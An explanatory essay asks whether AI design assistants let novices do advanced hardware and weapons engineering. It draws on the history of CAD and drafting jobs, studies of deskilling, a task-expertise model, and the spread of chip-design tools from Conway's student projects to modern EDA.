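# Whether AI design assistants lower the expertise needed for advanced hardware and weapons engineering

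## The question, the tools and the people who use them

A design assistant is software that does part of an engineer's design work. Examples range from programs for drawing mechanical parts or laying out computer chips to AI models that write a design themselves and run the other programs to check it. It is unclear whether the AI models mainly make trained engineers more productive or let untrained people do work that used to need a trained engineer. The answer matters most for weapons, because a shortage of skilled people may be part of what keeps some groups from building the weapons they want.

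Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In January, *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (Krupp, Venn and Wehn, 2026) reported that 18 German high-school students who had never designed a chip produced eight small chip designs ready for manufacture in a 90-minute session with an AI chat program. In September, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that several projects had used Claude to write software for weapons. The people running those projects already had expertise in their hardware and access to it.

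Neither fact proves much on its own. The students followed a process that chip engineers had laid out for them, with an instructor in the room. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had caught, so an untrained person who soon gave up would be unlikely to appear among them.

### What the tools do

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs record the shape of a part or structure, including its lengths, angles and thicknesses and how its surfaces meet. Users can usually tie these to named values, so that changing one wall thickness updates everything that depends on it. Engineers use separate simulation software to predict whether the part will work. The common method for solid parts, finite-element analysis, divides the shape into thousands of small pieces and computes how far each one stretches or bends under a load. The user has to supply the material, the loads and the places where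 parts touch. If the set-up is wrong, the software can still produce a plausible-looking result, but for a different problem from the one the user meant to solve.

Engineers design chips with programs called electronic design automation (EDA). The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), an export-control rule, defines them as tools for designing, analysing, optimising and validating integrated circuits or circuit boards. The designer starts with code that describes how signals flow through the circuit and what logic acts on them, down to the elements that each store a single bit. One program converts that code into a network of logic gates. Others place every gate on the silicon and draw the wires between them. This produces a layout file from which a factory can make the masks that print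 the chip. Engineers call the release of the finished layout "tape-out". Along the way, EDA programs also check the design for problems such as signals that arrive too late.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, running tools such as CAD, simulation or EDA programs and reacting to the results. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a metal stent, the small mesh tube that doctors expand inside a blood vessel, and asked for a version that strained less at its bends. In each round, the agent wrote up to three design files. Other software built each shape in CAD, ran a simulation of about two hours and returned the strain at every bend. The agent analysed these results with its own code before proposing the next round. Within 15 simulations, it had cut the strain measure by 32%. Tosca, an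 industrial optimisation program, cut it by 10% with the same number of simulations and its standard settings, though Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might have got a better result from it. People had written the simulation set-up and the adjustable CAD model before the agent began.

### From requirements to repair

Design is one of several stages in a hardware project, and a small weather station is a harmless example that shows the others. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), an American research body, publishes free plans for a station built largely from 3D-printed parts. *More science with less* (Theisen, Ungar and colleagues, 2020) describes a University of Oklahoma project that built one and ran it for eight months. The project was set up partly to teach undergraduate meteorologists practical skills.

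A project begins with requirements for what the device must do, how well, and in what conditions. UCAR's manual, *3D-Printed Automatic Weather Station (3D-PAWS)*, follows the World Meteorological Organization's guidance on instruments but departs from common practice in places. The station's wind sensors are usually about 2 metres above the ground, whereas many official networks mount theirs at 10. Knowing which requirements can be relaxed, and what will be lost as a result, already takes some expertise.

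The published plans covered most of the next step, design. But the Oklahoma team had to thicken the wall of the rain gauge's funnel because the original design did not print cleanly, and they had to devise a frame for a site where they could not anchor the station in the ground. They had more trouble with the software. The programs that came with the plans would not run on their version of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so they had to piece together replacements from existing code.

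The station had more than 100 printed parts, some of which were prone to warping. UCAR estimates that making a whole station takes about a week. Testing takes much longer. UCAR's *Testing and Data Validation* lists laboratory trials, wind-tunnel trials and field comparison with calibrated instruments. In Oklahoma, the team placed their station about 70 metres from a professional one and compared readings from August to April. Most of the measurements agreed well, but wind direction had a root-mean-square error of 78 degrees.

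The team began making repairs early. It replaced the first pressure sensor because it gave large errors, and the humidity sensor failed from corrosion in the sixth month. UCAR's *Station Maintenance* treats such repairs as routine and gives instructions for inspecting, cleaning and replacing parts.

The case is useful because the builders started with a complete, free design from experts, which is roughly what an ideal AI design assistant would provide. Much of the remaining work was done with the printer, at the computer and in the field.

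### Who the users are, and what a tool changes for them

Three kinds of user matter for this question. A novice has no training in the task's field or a related one. An adjacent specialist trained in a related field but lacks one speciality that the task needs. One example is a meteorology student who knows what a believable humidity reading looks like but has never built an instrument. An expert could do the task well without AI. Which label applies depends on both the person and the task. A radar engineer may be an expert on antennas, an adjacent specialist on the software that steers them, and a novice in a chemistry laboratory.

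Krupp and colleagues, who teach chip design, instead group people by how far they have progressed as learners: advanced learners such as doctoral students, interested early learners, and a much larger public of pupils, hobbyists and new undergraduates with no experience of the subject. This grouping leaves out people with deep training in a related field, who matter a good deal when the subject is weapons.

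A tool can change the skill floor, which is the least skill a person needs to produce a working result, and the skill ceiling, which is the best result the most skilled users can reach. A program that turned a one-line request for the weather station's funnel into a file that prints properly on the printer at hand would lower the floor. Somebody who had never opened a CAD program could now get a funnel that catches rain, while a seasoned instrument-maker would get nothing better than they could already draw. A program that simulated how gusts carry raindrops past the rim, but needed careful set-up by someone who understands airflow, would raise only the ceiling. The instrument-maker could build a more accurate gauge than before, but the beginner would be no better off. A program that drew the funnel, set up the airflow study and explained the result to any user could lower the floor and raise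 the ceiling.

The student chips are evidence about the minimum expertise a designer needs, at least for small designs that follow a prepared process. In the stent project, engineers had built the whole system the agent worked within, so that project is evidence about the most that experts can achieve with AI.

Making it easier to start a design does not by itself lower the floor, because a half-finished chip does not count under the definition above. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a student league for AI-assisted chip design that grew from 40 teams to 108 over two annual cycles. Twenty-two teams completed its four design phases, and the organisers concluded that finishing is the main difficulty, more than getting access.

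### The argument that AI widens access

The worry about weapons is a claim about floors. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Lack of expertise is what stops many actors who would otherwise build something dangerous.
2. AI supplies the kind of expertise they lack.
3. People without that expertise can use what AI supplies, and notice its errors.
4. Materials, manufacture and testing do not stop them anyway.

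Together these amount to a threat model, meaning a stated account of who might cause harm, with what means and by what steps. Anthropic asserts the conclusion for hacking: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It says lone operators now sustain campaigns against many victims that a year earlier would have taken a group of skilled people. But hacking is the most favorable case for the argument. The product is software, so there is nothing to machine or test-fire, and an attacker often finds out within minutes whether a step worked. The premise about materials and manufacture therefore holds almost automatically for hacking, and the one about noticing errors is easy to support, whereas both have to be demonstrated for hardware.

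Whether a lack of expertise is what holds people back depends on the group. Some lack money, a supplier or any wish to build a weapon, and better engineering advice doesn't change that.

The claim that AI supplies the missing expertise has some direct support. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that on some military and intelligence tasks, models did what only a small number of highly trained people could do before. But testing a model alone doesn't measure uplift, the usual term for how much better people do with AI than with the other resources they would have had. The Oklahoma team already had expert plans, so an AI that drew the same station would have given them close to zero uplift on the basic design, and probably a lot on the software. AI may also be unable to pass on much tacit knowledge, the know-how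 that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from someone who has it.

The premise about errors looks the weakest of the four, partly because bad designs can look good. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked four AI models to turn plain requests for things like clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters into working mechanisms, then tested the results in a physics simulation. At least one model succeeded on 34 of the 46 tasks, but the strongest model solved only 5 of the 15 hardest. Some faults were not visible in a picture of the design, so a novice who judged by appearance would have approved machines that jam or drop their load.

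The best reply comes from the same experiment. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a structured set of physical tests and detailed feedback on each failure, GPT-6 Astra went from solving 8 tasks to solving 22. Software can therefore do part of the verification, the checking of whether a design does what it should, and the user need not be the one who spots the fault. It is unclear how far this goes, because the researchers had already set the requirements for each of the 46 mechanisms, and a novice would find that work hard. Automated checking can also fail. In a side experiment on a simple bar, Starostina and colleagues had six models write the simulation set-up. Five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest accepted set-ups that ran smoothly and reported success but measured something other than what was intended. Someone with no training would have had little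 reason to doubt that report.

The weather station's builders used cheap, legal parts and could test it in the open for as long as they liked, but its wind vane still did not work properly. A weapons project also has to get materials, build the device and test it, but its parts may be hard to buy and its tests may attract attention.

The four premises also have to hold for the same people. If each held independently for seven in ten would-be builders, all four would hold for about a quarter of them (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Even that is probably too high, because groups with a workshop, suppliers and somewhere to test tend to have engineers already. The actors who lack only expertise could therefore be a small set. They could still be dangerous, and a small fraction of a large population can be a lot of people, so their number is worth estimating.

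### Two rival claims

One rival view is that AI mainly amplifies experts. An expert knows which problem to pose, sets up the tools correctly and throws out the bad answers, so the same assistant is more useful to an expert. The stent fits this view, as does the remark by Krupp and colleagues that earlier work on AI for chip design concentrated on making experienced designers more productive. But that focus reflects what toolmakers chose to build and is little evidence of what beginners could have done with AI. If amplification is the main effect, the number of actors able to build advanced weapons stays about the same, and those who already can, mainly states and arms manufacturers, get better weapons sooner.

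The other rival view is that AI mainly fills gaps in teams that already have some skill. The typical beneficiary is a specialist in an adjacent field, or a group that has good mechanical engineers but nobody to write its control software. Anthropic describes a clear example, a cell in Yemen that used Anthropic's coding agent in place of human software engineers. Filling gaps increases the number of capable actors, but only from the limited pool of those who lacked one or two specialities.

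These claims lead to different predictions. If AI widens access, people with no relevant background should be finishing real projects, including building and testing. If it amplifies existing expertise, experts should pull further ahead of beginners when both get the same assistant. If it fills gaps, most successes should come from people with related skills, and novices should stall at the stages where nobody on the team can tell a good result from a bad one.

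Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure the expertise needed for a software task or for a whole device. When a mechanical engineer uses an AI assistant to get working control software for the first time, that is evidence that the software task now requires less expertise. Measured against the whole device, the same case is evidence that the assistant filled a gap in a skilled team. The whole device is the better unit for estimating misuse, because control software does no harm until somebody has built the device it controls.

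## What computer-aided design did to drafters and engineers

CAD spread through engineering firms in the 1970s and 1980s, long enough ago to show who gained from it. The arguments about it resembled today's arguments about AI. Some designers feared that it would reduce them to tending machines, while many managers assumed that it would let them hire less skilled staff. The most exposed group were drafters, who turn an engineer's design into the technical drawings that a workshop builds from. If design assistants let untrained people do expert work, machine design should have been one of the first fields where that happened.

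### Skill in the job, the worker and the population

Deskilling means a fall in skill and upskilling a rise, but writers use both words sometimes for the skill a job requires and sometimes for the skill workers have. One can change without the other, and neither is the same as the number of people who can do the job.

When a firm replaces its drawing boards with CAD, the job immediately stops requiring a steady hand with an ink pen. Drafters who trained on the board keep that skill for a while, but their successors may never learn it. Whether more people can now do the job depends on what else it requires. If drafters must also run the software and know what the factory's machines can cut, fewer people may qualify than before. The number of qualified people can also grow without any change in the job, because colleges train more drafters.

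Estimates of misuse depend on how many people can do the work, because lowering the skill required matters only if more people can then do it. Most research on CAD measured something other than this number, usually hiring criteria, qualifications or pay.

### The deskilling thesis

Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith who became a publisher, gave the deskilling thesis its best-known form in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers study how skilled people work, move the planning into an office, and divide the rest into simple tasks for lower-paid workers. Machines help because managers can build the plan into them. Braverman saw the loss of skill as a goal of managers, not a side effect of technology, because it lowered wages and made workers easier to replace.

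Mike Cooley, a design engineer and trade unionist at the British aerospace firm Lucas, extended the argument to drawing offices in *Architect or Bee?* (1980). The title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even a poor architect, unlike the best bee, imagines a building before putting it up. Cooley feared that CAD would stop designers from doing this. They would choose from the computer's standard solutions at the computer's pace, and would lose the feel for materials and shapes they had gained from drawing and workshop experience.

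In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied numerical control, in which a coded program steers a machine tool such as a lathe. In an alternative called record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist making the first part by hand, then repeated the movements. With numerical control, a programmer could write the instructions in an office instead. Noble argued that numerical control won partly because managers and the US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, preferred a method that did not leave the machinist in charge.

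Some independent evidence supports Noble. Researchers for the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984), a study for the US Congress, spent a day in each of seven small metalworking shops in New England. Managers said they had bought numerically controlled machines partly because qualified machinists seemed scarce, and that they wanted to move skill from the shop floor into the program. Highly skilled machinists disliked the new machines unless they got to do some of the programming. But most owners still valued skilled operators, and a few shops had begun to let machinists write or edit programs. Machinists' jobs on the same machine could therefore differ considerably, depending on what the owner wanted.

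Even where the owners succeeded, most of the skill moved from the machine's operator to the programmer, who had to write a program that cut the part correctly. A newcomer could perhaps have minded the machine, but could not have made a new part with it alone. Individual jobs can lose skill, as Braverman described, while the minimum skill needed to make the whole product stays the same.

### What happened in drawing offices

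In 1984 the standard forecast was that CAD would reduce drafting jobs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984) argued that because CAD cut the hours needed for each drawing, firms would need fewer drafters unless design work grew a great deal. But it noted in a footnote that Tupperware, the maker of plastic containers, had hired more drafters after adopting CAD because the department could now produce more.

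In *Computer-aided design* (1989), Harold Salzman tested the forecast that software would replace drafters by comparing the adoption of mechanical CAD with drafter employment in the aerospace and automobile industries. Drafting jobs had risen as adoption rose. This counts against the forecast, but it does not prove that CAD created the jobs. A company with many orders can afford new software and also needs more drafters, and 1980s aerospace depended heavily on defence spending.

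Salzman also studied printed circuit board designers and asked how much of their work software could automate. He suggested that firms face a trade-off between automating design and innovating in their products. This is plausible, because a program applies rules that people have already worked out, and those rules fit best when the next product resembles the last one. He also pointed to programming flaws and changing market demands as other limits on automation.

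Paul Adler, a management researcher at Stanford, studied skills more directly. *CAD/CAM* (Adler, 1989) drew on visits to nine US electronics businesses and four aircraft companies that were linking CAD to computer-aided manufacturing, in which computers run the machines that make the product. He focused on circuit boards in the electronics businesses and hydraulic tubing in the aircraft companies. *The skill requirements of CAD/CAM* (Adler, 1990) described a trend towards higher skills, and *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies* (Adler, 1991) set out what had changed for each group of staff.

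Firms employed fewer drafters for each design engineer. The drafters who stayed did less manual drawing but had to solve more abstract problems, know more about computers and better understand what the factory could make. Adler judged that the new demands outweighed the ones that disappeared, and reported that most drafting managers had begun to ask recruits for at least a two-year college degree. Design engineers had to learn more about manufacturing, because the factory's machines now ran directly from their data. The largest change was among manufacturing engineers, who plan how a factory will make a product. In one circuit-board shop, the share of these engineers with degrees rose from 40% in 1980 to 68% in 1986. In another, it rose from under 15% in 1976 to 100% in 1986.

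Several things weaken this evidence somewhat. Adler looked for best practice, so his companies may have invested more in their staff than most did. A degree is also a poor measure of what a job requires, since employers ask for degrees more often when graduates are plentiful. Younger engineers were better qualified anyway. In a 1979 survey of 6,600 manufacturing engineers, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, 49% of all respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 61% of those in their twenties. That generational shift could explain part of the rise in the first shop, but hardly the rise in the second. Still, Adler's evidence makes it unlikely that these firms were filling their drawing offices with untrained people.

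Adler attributed the pattern to firms automating further and making more complicated products. Both demanded more of their staff, even though a given task might need less skill than before. In 1983, a manager at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney said that designing an aircraft engine took about as long as it had in 1956, but that the engines had become vastly more complex.

That explanation makes the CAD record less reassuring. An engine maker uses its gains to build better engines because its rivals do the same. Someone content with a simple, decades-old product doesn't face that pressure and could use the whole gain to get by with less work or less skill. Rising requirements at competitive firms could therefore hide a drop in the minimum skill needed for older, cruder designs.

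Drawing was also a small part of what held projects up. Adler found that a change to an aircraft design took five months on average, although the work itself came to about 48 hours. At eight hours a day and 20 days a month, that is 6% of the time. The rest was waiting, and a faster drawing program does little about waiting. (A person working alone would have less of it, but also nobody to check the drawing.)

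For *Flexible Sketches and Inflexible Data Bases* (1991), the sociologist Kathryn Henderson observed engineers redesigning a turbine engine package. She reported that if nobody brought a drawing to a design meeting, someone would sketch one on the whiteboard as soon as people began to talk (quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Conscription devices, boundary objects, and GDocs*, 2020). She called such drawings conscription devices because they pull people into the work. They are also boundary objects, which each group can read for its own purposes. For example, a welder looks for the joints, and a buyer looks for the parts to order. Henderson worried that CAD's fixed formats would make these exchanges harder.

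One close study cannot establish how much design work depends on such meetings, but it identifies a kind of help that a CAD program does not give an untrained user. The user can get a clean drawing from the program, but not a machinist's remark that no cutting tool can reach one of the corners. Much of the tacit knowledge in a drawing office passed between people in this way.

Braverman's thesis has held up better for factory workers than for drafters and engineers. *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2019) used wage and employment data from more than 150 countries and found deskilling among production workers over more than six decades. Kunst notes that recent research on rich countries has found more upskilling than deskilling overall, but that Americans without a college degree have fared much worse.

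### Why it matters which tasks go first

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson offer an explanation for the difference. They argue that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the easier or the harder tasks in a job. If it removes the easier ones, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so wages rise and fewer people hold the job. If it removes the harder ones, less expert people can enter, so employment rises and wages fall.

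Their model ranks tasks and workers on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do a task of difficulty *t* only if *e* ≥ *t*. Each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and anyone in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task sets the entry requirement. The model assumes workers are spread evenly along the scale, so if that task has a difficulty of 0.8, one worker in five can do the job.

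A simplified drafter has three tasks. Tracing means making a clean copy of an existing drawing. Dimensioning means deciding which lengths and angles to mark so that a workshop can make the part. Tolerance decisions set how far each measurement may stray: a shaft that must turn in a bearing might need to be accurate to a few hundredths of a millimetre, while its outer cover can be a millimetre off. Setting them well takes knowledge of how the parts fit together and what precision will cost. With invented difficulties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the model gives these results:

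| Tasks left to the drafter | Average difficulty | Hardest task | Workers able to do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Dimensioning and tolerances | 0.65 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Tolerances only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Tracing and dimensioning | 0.35 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Tracing only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If software takes over tracing first and dimensioning second, the job becomes harder on average and no new people can do it. Once software also takes over the tolerance decisions, only easy work remains, and the share of people who can do the job jumps from 20% to 100%. If software takes over the tolerance decisions first, that share grows at every step. So even if automation has let in no beginners for a long time, that is weak evidence about what will happen when software takes over the last hard task.

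The table also shows where the strict model differs from a real drawing office. Under the strict ranking, automating tracing disqualifies nobody, because everyone who can set tolerances can also trace. In practice, offices gave tracing to juniors, who learned the rest of the trade while doing it. Once tracing was automated, people who could only trace could no longer get a job in which to learn the rest.

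To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. They used the wording of each task to score the expertise it required, assuming that rare words tied to a particular field tend to mark specialised work. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly their easier tasks, and their numbers fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018 while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks. Over the same period, their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

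The pattern held across occupations, which makes it more convincing than a pair of examples. But word rarity is a rough measure of difficulty, and other factors also affected employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one got more done, and the growth of warehousing probably added jobs for inventory clerks.

CAD mainly automated drafters' easier tasks. It ended tracing, made corrections quick and could calculate lengths from a drawn shape. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still lists specifying dimensions among drafters' duties in *Drafters* (2026). On this theory, drafting should have become more demanding and harder to enter, and Adler observed that it did.

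The theory fits less well in two respects. It assumes that the remaining tasks stay with the same occupation, but CAD let engineers take over many of the drafters' tasks. It also treats a task as automated only when a machine can complete it without an expert. If software proposes a tolerance and a person has to judge whether to trust it, the job still includes the hard task in a different form. Even engineers have missed errors in software output, and some structures have failed after faulty computer analysis.

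In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the theory to AI and expect it to raise barriers to some occupations and widen access to others. For weapons engineering, then, the hardest task that still needs a person is a better guide to who can take part than the average amount of work that AI saves.

### What the job counts can show

Official figures put the number of drafters in the US at about 216,000 in 2002 and about 253,000 in 2006, the latter according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008). The number had fallen to 199,800 by 2012, according to Bureau figures reprinted on Athens Technical College's *Drafting Technology* page, and the college later gave 200,900 for 2019. The Bureau puts the number at 180,200 for 2025 and projects 181,400 for 2035.

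Construction probably explains why drafter employment rose 17% in four years and then fell 21% in six. More than half of today's drafters work on buildings and civil engineering, and those years included a housing boom and a crash. CAD cannot explain the changes, because it was standard well before 2006.

The United States had 49,600 mechanical drafters in 2022, according to O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*, and 42,100 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 39,600 in 2035. It attributes the decline to CAD, which makes drafters more productive and lets engineers do many of the tasks that drafters used to do. The bureau projects 11% growth for mechanical engineers over the same decade, and its *Mechanical Engineers* (2026) counts 298,500 of them. That is about seven mechanical engineers for every mechanical drafter, and the ratio would exceed eight by 2035. By contrast,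 firms in the industry once had few designers and many drafters, according to *Survey of the Current Academic and Industrial Trends in Utilizing the CADD*.

The number of mechanical drafters has been falling while their real pay has hardly changed. In the figures published with the 2006 count, the middle half earned between $34,680 and $55,130, or about $55,000 to $88,000 after adjusting for the roughly 60% rise in consumer prices since then. The median in 2025 was $71,550, near the middle of that range. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict rising pay if the job had simply come to require more expertise, and more drafters on lower pay if it had opened to beginners. Flat pay and falling numbers look more like an occupation that is losing its tasks to another one, in this case engineering.

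None of these figures measures how many people could do the work. Employment depends on how much design customers want as well as how long each design takes. If an industry produces three times as many drawings and each takes a third of the time, the number of jobs stays the same, even if the work now requires more or less skill. The count of drafters also leaves out engineers who now draw their own parts, and no count includes hobbyists who design brackets at home.

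### Who designs machines now

Drafting has largely merged into engineering, and the work has moved towards people with more training. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1984 that more terminals and better software would leave less reason to give drawing to a specialist. An engineer who once depended on a drafter can now produce the drawings alone. CAD filled a gap for people who already had most of the skills, so a project needed fewer people. That effect matters in its own right for misuse, because a small group is easier to assemble and hide than a large one.

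The Office of Technology Assessment did, however, report that technicians were doing work that firms had previously given to professionals, and the career publisher Vault writes that drafters increasingly do work that engineers and architects used to do. Neither source gives figures for how many people made this move. These technicians and drafters were not novices, since they had technical training and worked beside engineers. Most drafters still work under an engineer or architect, and mechanical engineers still normally need a bachelor's degree. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that being promoted to an engineering post without a degree might become harder, though job advertisements of the time suggested that some employers would still accept several years of experience instead. Hiring rules are an imperfect guide to ability, but if CAD had enabled many untrained people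 to design engines or gearboxes, some employers would presumably have hired them.

Salzman, Adler and the Office of Technology Assessment all studied industry when CAD workstations were expensive, so they could not have seen what amateurs would do once the software became cheap and anyone could buy a 3D printer. Amateurs now design simple parts, and far more people print or adapt parts from shared files, including files for firearms. The meteorologists in Oklahoma who thickened the wall of their rain-gauge funnel belong in this group. CAD probably did lower the expertise needed for single parts that a user can print, try and print again.

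There is no comparable sign for complex machines, probably because CAD left the hard decisions to engineers. A beginner with the best CAD program of 2010 could draw a gearbox precisely without knowing how thick to make the teeth. This history is less reassuring about AI agents such as the one that redesigned the stent, because they now propose the shape as well as draw it. Chip designers got software of that kind much earlier, in EDA programs that choose the gates and route the wires.

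## What design automation did to chip designers

In 1987 the software company Synopsys released the first commercial program for logic synthesis, the step that turns a designer's code into logic gates. Simple chips became far easier to design, but advanced chips came to require bigger teams and more kinds of specialists.

### How abstraction saves skill

Abstraction means working with a simplified description and relying on someone else, or on a program, to fill in the details correctly. Early chip designers had little of it. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes how engineers in the 1960s and 1970s sketched layouts on graph paper, and technicians then cut the shapes for each layer out of red film with craft knives, where one slip could ruin weeks of work.

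A four-bit counter is a small circuit that counts clock ticks from 0 to 15 and then starts again. An engineer designing one by hand had to work out its logic, build each gate from transistors, draw every transistor as a set of overlapping shapes, and follow the factory's rules for spacing those shapes. Today a designer writes a few lines of code, of which the essential one is `count <= count + 1`.

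Logic synthesis turns that line into a rule for each of the four bits. The lowest bit, q0, flips on every tick. Each higher bit flips only if all the bits below it are 1, which is why going from 7 to 8 (0111 to 1000 in binary) changes all four. If ⊕ stands for a gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and ∧ for a gate that outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, the next values are:

- q0 ← not q0
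- q1 ← q1 ⊕ q0
- q2 ← q2 ⊕ (q0 ∧ q1)
- q3 ← q3 ⊕ (q0 ∧ q1 ∧ q2)

The program then picks gates from a library of ready-drawn gates for a particular factory. The resulting circuit has four memory elements, one per bit, and about half a dozen gates. The designer no longer needs to know how to derive these equations, simplify them or make a gate out of transistors.

Placement software arranges the gates in rows on the silicon, with connected gates close together. It also adds a branching wire that carries the clock signal to all four memory elements at almost the same moment. The designer no longer needs to know how to pack a layout or balance a clock. Routing software then connects the gates through several layers of metal, following the factory's rules for wire width and spacing so the designer doesn't need to know them.

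Another program checks the timing. The slowest signal in the counter leaves the memory element for q0, passes through two gates, and must reach the element for q3 slightly before the next tick:

clock period ≥ memory delay + ∧ delay + ⊕ delay + set-up time

If the delays were, for illustration, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 nanoseconds, they would total 0.40 nanoseconds, and the counter could run at up to 2.5 billion ticks a second. At 50 million ticks a second, each tick lasts 20 nanoseconds, 50 times as long as the circuit needs, so a beginner can ignore timing. Someone designing a processor for 5 billion ticks a second has only 0.2 nanoseconds per tick and has to account for every delay. In advanced chips, the wires also cause more delay than the gates, so engineers can't be sure a circuit is fast enough until the software has placed and wired it.

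Abstraction removed much of the knowledge needed to build a circuit, but much less of the knowledge needed to check one. The designer still has to know what the counter is for. If it should stop at 9 but the designer describes one that goes to 15, the software will build it without a warning. A circuit this small is easy to check, because 16 values with the reset signal on or off make only 32 cases, and a simulator can run them all in an instant. But the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory, and 100 bits have about 10³⁰. ITRS's *Design* (2011), part of a technology forecast that the chip industry compiled jointly, warned that no known method can prove the correctness of some designs with fewer than a hundred memory elements, while others with thousands are easy to prove correct.

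### How students came to make chips

University students were making their own chips several years before logic synthesis went on sale. They first needed a simpler set of rules and a factory that would take their work.

In 1976, Lynn Conway, a computer architect at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, began working on chip design with Carver Mead, a device physicist at Caltech. Conway (2012), in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, recalls that outsiders could rarely get a prototype made because factories built chips only for their own designers. Each manufacturing process also had its own book of layout rules, often 40 pages or more, which let experts minimize wasted space.

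In 1977 Conway proposed a two-page set of design rules that stated every dimension as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda). The factory sets λ to half the largest of its minimum widths and spacings. Metal wires must be at least 3λ wide, and wires in the two layers that form the transistors at least 2λ. When λ is 3 micrometres, those minimum widths are 9 and 6 micrometres. When a better process reduces λ to 2.5 micrometres, they become 7.5 and 5, and the same drawing still works.

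Conway calls the earliest version of the rules "crude and non-optimal", because rounding everything up to a common unit wastes silicon. That waste would have mattered to a company selling millions of chips, but not to a student who wanted one working prototype. The rules gave up some peak performance so that people could design chips with much less expertise. Specialists who judged the rules by the standards of their own speciality thought them naive.

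Conway tried the method at MIT in the autumn of 1978. Her 32 students spent half a semester learning it and the other half designing. They had only basic software and checked the layout rules by hand. On 6 December she sent 19 projects to California over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and on 18 January the packaged chips were on their way back. One student's image memory worked completely. Another student, Guy Steele, designed an entire microprocessor, which failed only because of three small wiring errors.

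A year later she repeated the exercise across 12 universities. The shared production run, MPC79, combined 82 projects by 124 designers on two sets of wafers, and the universities received their packaged chips 29 days after the deadline. Another run in spring 1980 carried 171 projects. The University of Southern California then took over the system with money from the US military research agency DARPA, and from early 1981 ran it as a permanent service called MOSIS. According to Conway, 120 universities were teaching the method within two years.

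These are Conway's figures for her own project, and they count chips made, whether or not they worked. A bigger qualification is that the people who gained most at first were specialists in related fields. *The MPC Adventures*, another of Conway's accounts, says that she and Mead were looking for methods that designers of digital systems could learn easily. Her MIT class was for final-year and master's students. Jim Clark, who learned chip design for MPC79 and used the result to found Silicon Graphics, was already an expert in computer graphics. The inventors of the RSA cipher put it on a chip the same way. Attempts to teach school pupils, such as the one by Krupp and colleagues in Germany, came much later.

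The students also did not learn how to manufacture chips. Micro Mask made the masks for both runs, and Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory processed the wafers and tested the transistors. Conway's group merged the files, cut up the wafers and wired each chip into its package. A colleague, Dick Lyon, had drawn the cells that connect a chip to the outside world, including those that protect it from static electricity. The students could do without this knowledge only because they could easily reach people who had it.

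Money still limits who can take part. According to the *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023), the smallest piece of silicon that some services sell on recent processes is 2 by 2 millimetres and costs close to $100,000. Even universities with strong chip-design programmes rely on industry contacts to pay for student chips.

### What happened at the leading edge

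Companies at the front of the industry had the best tools and used them to build bigger chips. ITRS put the output of one designer at 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and found that it grew by an average of 31.2% a year until 2011. That compounds to about 1.2 million gates, a 300-fold rise. The roadmap's cost model shows why design departments did not shrink to match:

labour cost = cost per engineer × complexity of the design ÷ productivity of the designer

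Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. On those figures, the work needed to design a new top-end chip rises by 25% a year (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25) and doubles roughly every three years. They give the example of a current AMD AI processor, which has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon. They count 13 stages between the first plan and volume production, several of which have their own specialists.

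The most famous estimate of the tools' value comes from the same roadmap, which put the hardware design cost of a chip for a portable consumer device at $25.7 million in 2011, against about $7.7 billion if design technology had not improved since 1993. Ten years earlier, ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) gave corresponding figures of $15 million and $342 million for a handheld organiser. The example chips differ, so the comparison is loose, but the estimated cost reduction from better tools grew from 23-fold to 300-fold, while the design cost itself still rose.

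Nobody would have paid $7.7 billion for that chip, so no company saved that amount. The figure's basis is also thin. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011) reported complaints that the roadmap's cost chart drew on only one company and one design, though Semico sells cost reports of its own. EDA suppliers could use such a figure to promote their products. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, an industry executive repeats it before recommending Cadence's verification products.

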